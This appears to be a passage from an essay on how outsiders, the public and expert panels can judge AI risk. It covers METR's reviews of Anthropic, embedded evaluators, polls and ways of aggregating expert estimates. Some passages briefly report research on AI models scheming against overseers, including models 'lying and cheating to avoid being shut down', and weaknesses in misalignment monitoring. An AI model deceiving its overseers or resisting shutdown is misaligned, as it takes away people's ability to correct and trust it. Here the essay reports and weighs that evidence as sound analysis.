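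Former staff have other limitations. Their knowledge goes out of date within months, and they may have a grievance or a new job with a competitor. Those who speak out are also likely to be more worried than those who stay.

A harder case arose in autumn 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) describes their open letter of 8 October, in which they denied mishandling anything and warned that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI replied that the researchers had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that it hadn't fired them for raising safety concerns. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports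 that the dispute involved people who had helped investigate a hack at the AI company Hugging Face.

An outsider can't tell from these statements who is right about the information. But even if OpenAI's account of the firings is correct, the researchers' warning about their colleagues could be too, because staff who have watched three colleagues lose their jobs may become more careful about what they tell outsiders. Their silence would then be weaker evidence that they have nothing to report.

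### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Another way to learn what insiders know is to send in outside experts. METR has done this several times at Anthropic. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the company's evidence alone, but other evidence, including METR's own tests, suggested that the model couldn't automate research.

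In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was little risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed that the risk had been low in July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

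METR agreed the risk was low, but the most important part is that it based this judgment on the model's limited ability to do harm. That reason will stop holding as models improve, and METR's own measurements show them improving quickly. A judgment based on good safeguards might have lasted longer.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's largest assessment, which followed in November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. They took no payment, but Anthropic let them use its models for free. They compared Anthropic's recent progress with its pace between March 2024 and October 2025. On tasks with clear specifications, they concluded, the pace had probably about doubled, but they said that a factor of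 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

The benchmark behind this gave 1.9 times, and other reasonable ways of analysing it gave from 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. METR's staff weren't unanimous, and they never tried the unreleased models themselves.

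METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish admitted that the redactions made the work harder to check. Redactions on this scale were new. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that apart from a few marked exceptions, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

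### Assessors inside the companies

Outside experts who work on a company's premises with access to its internal information are called embedded assessors or evaluators. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six members have company equipment and can use internal tools. Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive information. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that the company can't veto their reports. It did have a veto over the October review but didn't use it.

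Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. One of its conditions for independence is that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company. METR appears to meet that condition, but it still needs Anthropic's consent to do another evaluation, and an evaluator that refuses a company's money can still want to stay on good terms with it.

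OpenAI announced its own arrangements in November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the people overseeing them. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

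The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* are tighter. Its staff, whom OpenAI must approve, have six weeks to examine the company's alignment tests. They will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can't publish results about it. The full report, including those results, will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

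Altman had pledged employee-level access in September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues they don't meet that pledge. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Even limited access can turn up incidents that a company has missed. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 records of its models' behaviour for security incidents and found three. It discovered a fourth while gathering files to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

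### Judging a verdict without the evidence

Readers of METR's November assessment have to trust METR much as Hardwig's patient trusts the cancer researcher. They have some good reasons to, since METR knows how to measure AI progress and saw far more than the public did. It also reached a conclusion less comfortable for Anthropic than the company's own public statement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. An evaluator that only wanted to please its host would probably not have written that. But many people at METR come from a community that has long expected AI to speed up its own development, so they may also be biased towards finding acceleration.

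The right to veto a report matters most when a company has several reviews to choose from. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being safe, and each reviewer is right 80% of the time. If the company commissions one review and must publish it whatever it concludes, a favourable review makes the model 80% likely to be safe. Now suppose the company secretly commissions three independent reviews and publishes just one favourable review if it gets any. It will have one to publish 99% of the time if the model is safe, but also 49% of the time if it isn't, so the published review makes the model only 67% likely to be safe. Anthropic's decision to let the critical October review appear is some evidence that it wasn't choosing reviews this way.

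Redactions are a different problem, because readers know the verdict but can't check how the evaluators reached it. The hidden evidence isn't necessarily damning. A method that makes AI research much faster is both a valuable trade secret and a warning sign, so even an honest company would want to hide it. Seeing the evidence might not settle the matter either, since METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

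A reader also can't safely extend the verdict to other questions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors, perhaps less than a year away. But METR's estimate concerned well-specified tasks at one company up to October 2026. To know whether the trend will continue, a reader would need to know what was causing it, and Anthropic removed some of the evidence about the cause.

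Having only the verdict also makes it harder to account for new information. If someone found a serious flaw in the benchmark next month, a reader with all the evidence could work out how much of the estimate still held, but a reader with only the verdict would have to ask METR.

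## Which AI safety questions belong to the public?

An evaluator who saw all of a company's secrets still couldn't tell from them whether it should release its next model. Suppose the model is so good at finding software flaws that hospitals could use it to repair their computer systems and criminals could use it to break into them. Deciding whether to release it requires judging how likely serious harm is, how bad it would be, who would suffer it, how much risk is acceptable, and who has the right to impose that risk on others.

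Research is most useful for estimating how likely harm is. Testers can measure how often the model finds a usable flaw, and security specialists can estimate how quickly hospitals would fix the flaws. Researchers can also learn a lot about how bad the harm would be, such as how many hospitals would have to close and for how long. But no measurement shows how many stolen medical records are as bad as one death. Researchers can probably work out who would suffer, perhaps small hospitals with no security staff, but not whether that is fair.

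Research can inform the last two parts only indirectly. A survey could show that 80% of people would accept the risk in return for the benefits, but it couldn't show that the other 20% have to accept it too. It is also unclear whose consent would count. A model released online reaches most of the world, so a vote in the United States wouldn't represent patients in Kenya.

### One probability, two decisions

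People who agree on the likelihood of a disaster can still reasonably disagree about what to do. The usual rule is to choose the action with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (Jeffrey, 1956) applies this rule to a skater who is 80% sure that the ice on a lake will hold. The skater should try the ice if falling in is as bad as skating is good, but should stay off if falling in is five times as bad.

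Suppose that releasing a model brings a benefit B if all goes well and a loss L if there is a disaster, and that holding it back brings neither. If the probability of disaster is p, the expected value of release is (1 − p) × B − p × L. It is positive only when p is less than B/(B + L).

Two people can agree that releasing a model has a 5% chance of causing a disaster and still disagree about whether to release it. One thinks the disaster would be 9 times as bad as the benefit is good, so she favours release if the chance of disaster is below 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. The other thinks it would be 99 times as bad, so his threshold is 1% and he opposes release. More research could end their dispute. If it lowered the estimate to 0.5%, both would release the model, and if it raised the estimate to 20%, neither would. Their values lead them to different decisions only while the estimate is between 1%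 and 10%.

Whoever makes the decision may not bear the whole loss. A company can't lose more than everything it has, however much damage its model does. If bankruptcy would be only four times as bad for its owners as a successful release would be good, their threshold is 20%. Owners who are neither reckless nor misinformed would then release the model at a 5% risk, even if everyone else's threshold were 1%.

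The formula leaves out whether a rival is about to release a similar model, in which case holding this one back would prevent less harm, and whether waiting three months for better safeguards might keep most of the benefit. It also adds up gains and losses regardless of who gets them. By that measure, a release that made a million people slightly richer and killed a few who had never agreed to the risk would be justified as long as the total came out positive. Many people could accept the arithmetic and still reject that trade.

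### How sure is sure enough?

In the example, researchers supply the 5% and everyone else supplies the values. The philosopher Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that values come in earlier, when scientists decide whether to accept a claim. Evidence never makes a scientific claim completely certain, so they have to decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly want more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's physicists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

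Jeffrey replied that scientists shouldn't accept or reject claims at all. If tests suggest that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus, the evidence might be good enough for a vet who wants to vaccinate a pet monkey but too weak for a doctor who wants to vaccinate a child. A scientist who declares the batch safe, or unsafe, will fail one of them. It would be better to tell both how likely the batch is to be safe and let each decide whether to use it.

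Rudner anticipated this reply. He said that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the claim that it is the right one, so the same problem arises. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept that claim either, but he admitted that his view faced serious, perhaps fatal, difficulties. For example, it needed a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probabilities, and nobody had one. AI takeover raises a practical difficulty too, because estimates of small probabilities depend heavily on how the question is asked.

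Philosophers call the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a claim *inductive risk*. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, gives two reasons why scientists can't leave weighing this risk entirely to decision-makers. People treat what scientists say as authoritative and act on it, so scientists share responsibility for the foreseeable results of their mistakes. Scientists also risk error long before they report anything, when they choose a method and classify and interpret their data, and decision-makers never see most of those choices.

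One of Douglas's examples is the standard of statistical significance in animal studies of dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals. Some animals get cancer whether or not they receive the chemical, so researchers have to decide how large a difference between the dosed and undosed animals counts as a real effect. A stricter standard produces fewer false alarms but misses more real dangers, and researchers can reduce both errors only by running a better experiment.

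An AI safety test involves the same choice. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model helps amateurs carry out a cyberattack, so she has 40 people try it with the model and another 40 try it without. Suppose also that the model doubles the success rate, from 20% to 40%. If she sets her standard so that a harmless model would cause a false alarm only one time in 20, she will miss the danger nearly four times in ten. If she accepts a false alarm one time in five, she will miss it about one time in eight. With 160 people in each group, she could keep the strict standard and almost never miss the danger, but the test would cost four times as much.

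In a safety test, the one-in-20 convention mainly protects the company from a false alarm. It seems cautious because scientists mostly use it to avoid announcing discoveries that aren't real. An evaluator who follows it out of habit has therefore taken a position, perhaps without noticing, on how to weigh a delayed product against a successful attack.

In Douglas's account, values can affect how much evidence is enough but can't serve as evidence, so scientists aren't free to believe whatever suits their politics. An evaluator who wants AI to slow down may ask for stronger proof before she calls a model safe, but she may not count her wish as a reason to think the model is dangerous.

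Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics rightly faulted Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments. She thinks these advisers can't avoid value judgements, for practical reasons. This seems right when they give advice in words rather than numbers. For example, METR agreed with Anthropic in its October review that the risk was low, but whether a risk counts as low depends on what is at stake. A 1% chance is low for a late train and very high for a plane crash, so readers who would draw the line elsewhere need to know roughly what probability "low" stands for.

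Rudner thought scientists come closer to objectivity by stating their value judgements precisely than by pretending to have none. An evaluator could do this by publishing the false alarm rate she is willing to tolerate and explaining why. A reader who cares more than she does about missed dangers could then give a reassuring result less weight.

### Should the knowledgeable rule?

If the technical work involves value judgments, it may seem simpler to let experts handle both. In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan makes a general case for *epistocracy*, or rule by the knowledgeable. He compares voters to a jury. If jurors convicted a man while ignoring the evidence, nobody would think the state had the right to punish him. Elections also impose decisions on people by force, and Brennan cites extensive research showing that most voters know very little about politics.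 He concludes that people have a right not to be subject to incompetent decisions, and he considers remedies such as extra votes for people who pass a test.

This argument has some force when applied to AI. If voters approved a dangerous model because they had confused it with a harmless one, the people it harmed would have good reason to complain, even if the vote had been fair.

David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that knowing better doesn't give anyone the right to rule. He asks the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Estlund accepts that some people know more than others about what governments should do. But he thinks political power has to be justifiable to everyone with a reasonable point of view, and reasonable people will disagree about who the wise are. AI safety illustrates this well, because even the people who might count as experts don't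 agree on who the experts are.

Brennan has a good reply. He claims only that incompetence takes authority away, not that competence gives it to anyone. One of his proposals is a council of well-informed people who could block laws but not make them. A technical body that could stop a company from releasing a model, but couldn't order a release or make rules, would fit this idea. It would have much less power than experts who governed. But a veto still imposes losses on people, such as patients who would have benefited from the model, and they may reasonably want a say in how cautious the body should be.

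Estlund also worries that any test for selecting knowledgeable people may favor people who share biases nobody has identified, and that these biases might do more harm than their knowledge does good. A Pew Research Center survey gives some reason to take this seriously. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) report in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* that 63% of the male AI experts they surveyed expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 36% of the female experts. The survey can't show which group is right, but a panel of experts drawn from a mostly male field would be more optimistic than one with equal numbers of men and women, even if every member were equally qualified.

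About 76% of the experts thought AI was more likely to benefit than harm them personally, while only 24% of the public thought the same about themselves. If both groups are right, leaving decisions about acceptable risk to AI experts would mean leaving them to people who stand to gain an unusually large share of the benefits.

### Are there moral experts?

Someone could accept all this and still want specialists to decide what risk is acceptable, as long as they were specialists in ethics. In *Moral Experts* (1972), the philosopher Peter Singer argued that such people could exist. A person who understands moral concepts, knows the arguments, and has plenty of time to gather facts and think should reach sound conclusions more often than someone with none of these advantages.

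That is plausible for some parts of the release decision. A philosopher can point out that a committee has counted the loss from extinction as 8 billion deaths without asking whether to include the people who would have been born later. Including them could make L thousands of times larger, which would make the acceptable probability thousands of times smaller. Most people wouldn't think of this by themselves, but they can decide better once they know about it.

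But the philosopher can't settle whether future people *should* count in that way, because philosophers disagree about that and about the basic theories of ethics. In a large 2020 survey of professional philosophers, roughly a third supported each of the three main approaches. No independent test shows who is right, so ethics is still one of Nguyen's cognitive islands.

*How to think about journalism in a world of experts* (Time, 2025) points out that doctors and epidemiologists know far more than other people about how to slow a virus, but have no exclusive knowledge of how to weigh personal freedom against illness and death. AI researchers likewise have no exclusive knowledge of whether a 1% risk is worth taking.

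A moral expert couldn't decide for the public whether a risk is worth taking, just as a surgeon can't decide for a patient whether an operation is worth the risk. Even if philosophers one day proved that everyone should accept a certain risk, Estlund's question would still apply, because being right about morality wouldn't put them in charge either.

### Can the public judge what experts say?

If the public is to decide what risk is acceptable, it still needs a source for the probability of harm. Anderson, in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), argues that policy can depend on science that citizens don't understand and still be democratic, as long as citizens can reliably judge whether trustworthy experts agree. Her criteria for judging experts are similar to Goldman's, but also include whether they have misled others and whether they keep repeating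 refuted claims. She shows that anyone with an ordinary education and web access could easily use these criteria to find out what climate scientists think about global warming.

Anderson admits that much of the American public nevertheless disagreed with climate scientists. Levy would take this as more evidence that novices can't choose experts well. Anderson largely blames the way people discuss politics, which could improve. Her evidence fits either view, because people may not do something even when they could do it easily.

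Her method works less well for AI takeover, because the specialists have no consensus, but learning that they disagree is still useful. Someone whose threshold is 1% only has to decide whether the chance of disaster is at least 1%, not whether Christiano or his critics are right. Most of the groups surveyed about AI catastrophe this century gave medians above 1%, though the superforecasters' median for extinction was below it. These estimates covered AI as a whole, so the risk from releasing a single model would usually be much lower. The decision is harder for someone whose threshold is 10%, because the experts' estimates fall on both sides of it.

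Collins and Evans worry about the opposite mistake, which is opening technical decisions to too many people. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), they accept that people without credentials sometimes know things that scientists have missed. After the Chernobyl disaster, for example, sheep farmers in Cumbria knew how their flocks grazed, and the scientists who advised them on radioactive fallout did not. But if some people without credentials should take part in technical decisions, it isn't obvious where to stop, which Collins and Evans call the problem of extension. They would include anyone with relevant experience, but not the whole public. On this view, the farmers belonged in the discussion because of what they knew about sheep, not because they were citizens.

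In the release example, this would bring in the people who maintain hospital computers, since they know how long repairs take. It wouldn't give the public a vote on how many flaws the model can find. Everyone would still have a say in the political part of the decision.

Douglas's argument makes that line harder to draw, because the evaluator's choice between false alarms and missed dangers is both technical and political. One way around this is for a public body to decide, before any tests begin, how many missed dangers it would tolerate to avoid one false alarm. The evaluators could then design the test to that standard and report the result, which nobody would vote on.

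### What the polls found

The best comparison of experts and the public comes from two surveys McClain and colleagues ran in 2024. In August, they questioned 5,410 American adults whom Pew had recruited by randomly sampling home addresses. The margin of error was 1.6 percentage points. Between August and October, they questioned 1,013 people who lived in the United States, worked on AI and had written for or presented at one of 21 conferences. Some of the conferences dealt with policy, business or ethics, so not all of these experts were engineers. Nobody knows the make-up of the whole profession, so the experts' answers represent only those who replied.

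| | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the US over the next 20 years will be positive | 17% | 56% |
| It will be negative | 35% | 15% |
| Not sure | 16% | 6% |
| Extremely or very concerned about AI eliminating jobs | 56% | 25% |
| Extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
| More concerned that the government won't go far enough in regulating AI than that it will go too far | About 60% | 56% |

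In the first row, "positive" combines a forecast with a judgement, so the gap may not be only a disagreement about facts. An expert and a cashier could both expect AI to make the country richer and put cashiers out of work, and still give different answers because they care about different things. Some of the gap probably comes from knowledge or experience. In 2024 nearly all the experts had used a chatbot, compared with a third of the public. On the purely factual question of whether AI would reduce the number of truck drivers, 62% of the experts said yes, compared with 33% of the public.

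Although the experts were much more optimistic than the public, the two groups were much closer on regulation and worried about some of the same harms. O'Donovan and colleagues found similar agreement when they surveyed researchers around the world and the British public. Both groups chose the same top three harms, which were disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. So what experts want doesn't always conflict with what the public wants.

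Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* on a newer poll by the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research centre NORC. The center interviewed 2,140 American adults from 24 to 28 September 2026, and the margin of error was 2.9 points. Asked about the speed of AI development, 64% chose "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers, but only about half said so of promoting innovation. When asked which party they trusted more to handle AI, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither.

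### What a poll can show

Many of the people who answered these questions knew little about AI. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) asked American adults how much they felt they knew about it, and 34% said "just some" and 19% "hardly anything". People often give an opinion anyway. In an American experiment, the political scientist George Bishop and colleagues (1980) asked people about a fictitious "Public Affairs Act of 1975", and about a third took a position on it.

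The majority's worry about the pace of AI doesn't seem to depend on forcing undecided people to choose. AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99%, which leaves almost no room for people who weren't sure. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February poll in which 16% said they weren't sure, but 63% still said "too quickly", almost the same share as in AP-NORC's September poll. The shares who said the pace was about right (19%) or too slow (2%) were lower than in AP-NORC's. The polls were seven months apart, so the comparison isn't exact.

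The gap between the parties is less stable. AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. YouGov (2026) had found 71% and 66% in a poll that ended on 1 June. Differences in method may explain why the gap was wider in the AP-NORC poll. But President Trump publicly opposed a slowdown between the two polls, and some Republicans may have deferred to him, though he is not a specialist.

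Even a stable answer can be hard to interpret, because people who answer "too fast" may be afraid of different things. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota who spoke to the AP's reporters, was most worried about losing his job, though he also mentioned the film *Terminator*. A government that banned driverless trucks and one that limited the training of new models could both claim to be doing what the 64% wanted. It is also easy to tell a pollster that human control is very important. The pollsters didn't ask what people would give up for it, such as getting a medical treatment five years sooner.

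Polls are good evidence of what people care about and whom they distrust, but fairly weak evidence of what they would choose if they knew the downsides. They are no guide to the probability of an AI takeover. The public has no special insight into the pace of AI progress either, as the late dates forecast by LEAP's public panel suggest.

### Two citizens' juries

*The Democratization of Science* defines democratizing science as giving the public more influence over it, making people's chances to have that influence more equal, and creating conditions in which people can work out where their interests lie. These are all matters of degree, and improving one may weaken another. A poll gives everyone an equal chance to be heard but hardly any time to learn. A citizens' jury gives up some of that equality so that participants can learn more. Organisers pick a few people to reflect the wider population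 and give them several days to question experts and argue.

Sabine van der Veer and colleagues (2021) describe two such juries in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*. In 2019, 18 people in Coventry and 18 in Manchester each spent five days considering how much accuracy they would give up in an AI system to get an explanation of its decisions. Engineers often face this choice because the most accurate systems tend to be the hardest to explain. The jurors considered four uses: diagnosing strokes, matching kidney donors with patients, screening job applicants, and deciding which offenders to offer a rehabilitation programme.

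In the two medical cases, the jurors generally preferred accuracy to explanations, because a patient with a stroke mostly needs the right diagnosis quickly. For job applicants and offenders, they thought explanations mattered at least as much as accuracy, because an explanation can help a rejected applicant do better next time and help people notice that a system is biased. An engineer who applied one rule about explanations to every system would have gone against the jurors' wishes in half of the cases, and technical skill would not have revealed the mistake.

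Thirty-six people are a small sample, and the organisers chose the witnesses and the cases. They also told the jurors how accurate each system was, so the jurors never had to decide which experts to believe about that. A jury on AI takeover would have no such agreed figures. If Christiano briefed one jury and Kapoor and colleagues briefed another, the two might well reach opposite verdicts even if they shared the same values. Instead of asking for a verdict, organisers could ask jurors how likely a disaster would have to be before they would refuse to let a company release a model that might also cure diseases. This would avoid much of the problem, because jurors could answer without knowing whose forecast is right.

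## How can divided expert opinion be turned into advice?

Officials who have decided how much risk is acceptable still need an estimate of the risk, and specialists' estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe range from a fraction of 1% to 50% or more. Such a divided group can produce advice in four main ways. Specialists can sign a joint statement, a panel can write an assessment, an organiser can combine separate estimates by a fixed procedure, or opponents can work together to find out why they disagree.

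### What a signature shows

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, published the one-sentence statement on extinction risk that the heads of three leading AI companies signed. More than 300 AI scientists also signed it, according to *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The signatories called reducing the risk a global priority but gave no probability. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can sign it as honestly as someone who puts it at 50%, so the signatures don't help a government choose between those figures.

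Nobody knows what share of the field the signatories represent. Three hundred signatories would be only 1.5% of the about 20,000 researchers AI Impacts invited to its survey that year, but there is no record of how many people saw the statement and refused to sign. The list was still good evidence that many accomplished scientists took the danger seriously.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit concerned with AI risk, published a statement that went further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed, and so did Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, who had all signed the 2023 statement, were not on the list at its launch. The 2023 statement had required nothing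 of them, whereas a ban would have restricted their companies. An outsider can learn more from a signature when the signatory has something to lose by signing. But Bannon and Hinton probably had different reasons for signing, which can't be learned from a list of names.

The proposed ban would prohibit anyone from building superintelligence while specialists are divided about its safety, but without it companies can go ahead despite the disagreement. The evidence is the same in both cases, so deciding who has to prove their case means deciding how much risk is acceptable.

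### Two international panels

A panel can describe the evidence and give reasons. After the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government commissioned Bengio to chair the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February. Bengio led a writing team of more than 30 people, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of a panel that commented on a draft. The report's list of those countries includes China but not the United States.

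Several people from opposite sides of the debate contributed. Kapoor and Bommasani belonged to the writing group, while Narayanan and Hinton were senior advisers, as was Dietterich, who had refused to answer the AI Impacts survey. It probably helped that none of them had to endorse the result. According to its disclaimer, the text doesn't necessarily represent the views of any contributor or government, or even of Bengio, who had final responsibility for it.

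The UK government's 2024 procedural notice, *International AI Safety Report*, tells the report's writers to acknowledge where and why experts disagree, and lets them note dissenting views. Bengio and colleagues do this well on jobs, explaining that economists disagree partly because they make different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people. A minister can use that explanation by watching which assumption turns out to be right. The report's advice on loss of control is less specific. The writers say that current systems lack the necessary capabilities, that the relevant capabilities are improving, and that policymakers must prepare for a risk whose "likelihood, nature, and timing remain uncertain". Kapoor and Hinton could probably both accept that, but it doesn't help a minister choose between their views.

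The United Nations has set up its own panel. Guterres explains in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. He recommended 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, according to Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026). The panel estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, so the country best placed to act on its advice opposed the panel from the start.

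The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes itself as a "broad consensus", and the panel doesn't expect any member to endorse every point. The members first met in March and finished the report by July. Their mandate is to document disagreements as well as agreement, and they give examples of subjects on which they can't yet draw confident conclusions, including productivity, jobs and biological weapons. Loss of control isn't among the examples, although specialists are deeply divided about it.

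Elsewhere the panel mentions models "lying and cheating to avoid being shut down". Bengio and colleagues describe similar experiments more carefully, noting that the examples were relatively simple and that in one case researchers had told the models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Readers who know Summerfield and colleagues' criticisms of scheming research will want that kind of detail.

Agreement between the two panels is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent groups. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and at least two other people, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, worked on both reports. The UN panel also cites the earlier report repeatedly, including for its central warning that it may be too late to act by the time evidence about AI is clear.

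Wording that seems neutral can also favor one side. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the UN panel defined AI without mentioning the people who design and train it, which could make it harder to hold them responsible. This criticism is fair to the definition but less fair to the whole report, because the panel also writes that private firms make many of the decisions about safeguards and release.

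### Why the climate panel is hard to copy

The obvious model for such panels is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Tony Oweke, a former AI negotiator at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, compares the UN's AI panel with the IPCC in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Governments help choose the IPCC's questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries, while scientists assess the evidence. A government that has approved a summary can't easily dismiss it later, but each assessment cycle takes six or seven years.

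The UN's AI panel reports every year and doesn't need governments to approve its text. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted governments to have some say in how the panel worked, but richer countries opposed anything that might let governments influence it. Nearly everyone agreed that technology companies shouldn't influence it, yet four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies.

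A six-year cycle would be too slow for AI. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By May, METR had estimated that the best model it had tested would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about three hours.

The state of the research is an even bigger obstacle. Climate scientists can test their models against more than a century of temperature records, and the IPCC can summarise results that many separate teams have reproduced. Evidence about the risks of future AI, however, consists largely of laboratory studies, modelling exercises and theory. The IPCC also defines its probability terms, so "very likely" means at least 90%. The UN panel warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods of managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but readers can't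 tell whether "may" means 1% or 50%. To use the IPCC's terms, the panel's members would first have to agree on a probability. They could instead publish the range of their individual estimates, with the reasons for the highest and lowest.

### Combining estimates by a rule

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American defence think tank, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Each expert answers alone. An organiser then sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts may revise their answers. After a few rounds, the organiser usually reports the median. Because nobody knows who said what, experts can't win others over by being famous or forceful.

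In an early trial, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 and moved much closer together in later rounds, but nobody could check whether the later answers were more accurate. The final agreement is valuable if people changed their answers because they heard a good argument, but it exaggerates what the group knows if they moved towards the middle because others were there. An organiser should therefore publish the first round of answers as well as the last.

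Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft in the Netherlands, developed a method that tests the experts first. They answer questions from their field to which the organiser already knows the answers. For each question, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range that she is 90% sure contains the truth. If her probabilities are right, about 5% of the true values will fall below her ranges, 45% between the bottom of the range and her middle estimate, 45% between her middle estimate and the top, and 5% above.

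Her calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, match those percentages no better than she did. Her informativeness score is higher if her ranges are narrower. Cooke multiplies the two scores and weights each expert in proportion to the product.

Suppose three experts answer 20 test questions, and their informativeness scores are 1, 2 and 3:

| Expert | True values below range / lower part / upper part / above range | Calibration | Informativeness | Product | Weight |
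|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 / 9 / 9 / 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 83% |
| Ben | 3 / 7 / 7 / 3 | 0.105 | 2 | 0.21 | 17% |
| Carla | 6 / 4 / 4 / 6 | 0.0000014 | 3 | 0.000004 | About 0% |

The organiser then asks how likely a certain safeguard is to fail within a year. Ana says 10%, Ben 20% and Carla 60%. The simple average is 30%, but the weighted average is about 12%. Carla gave the narrowest ranges, but the true answer fell outside them 12 times out of 20, so her estimate gets almost no weight.

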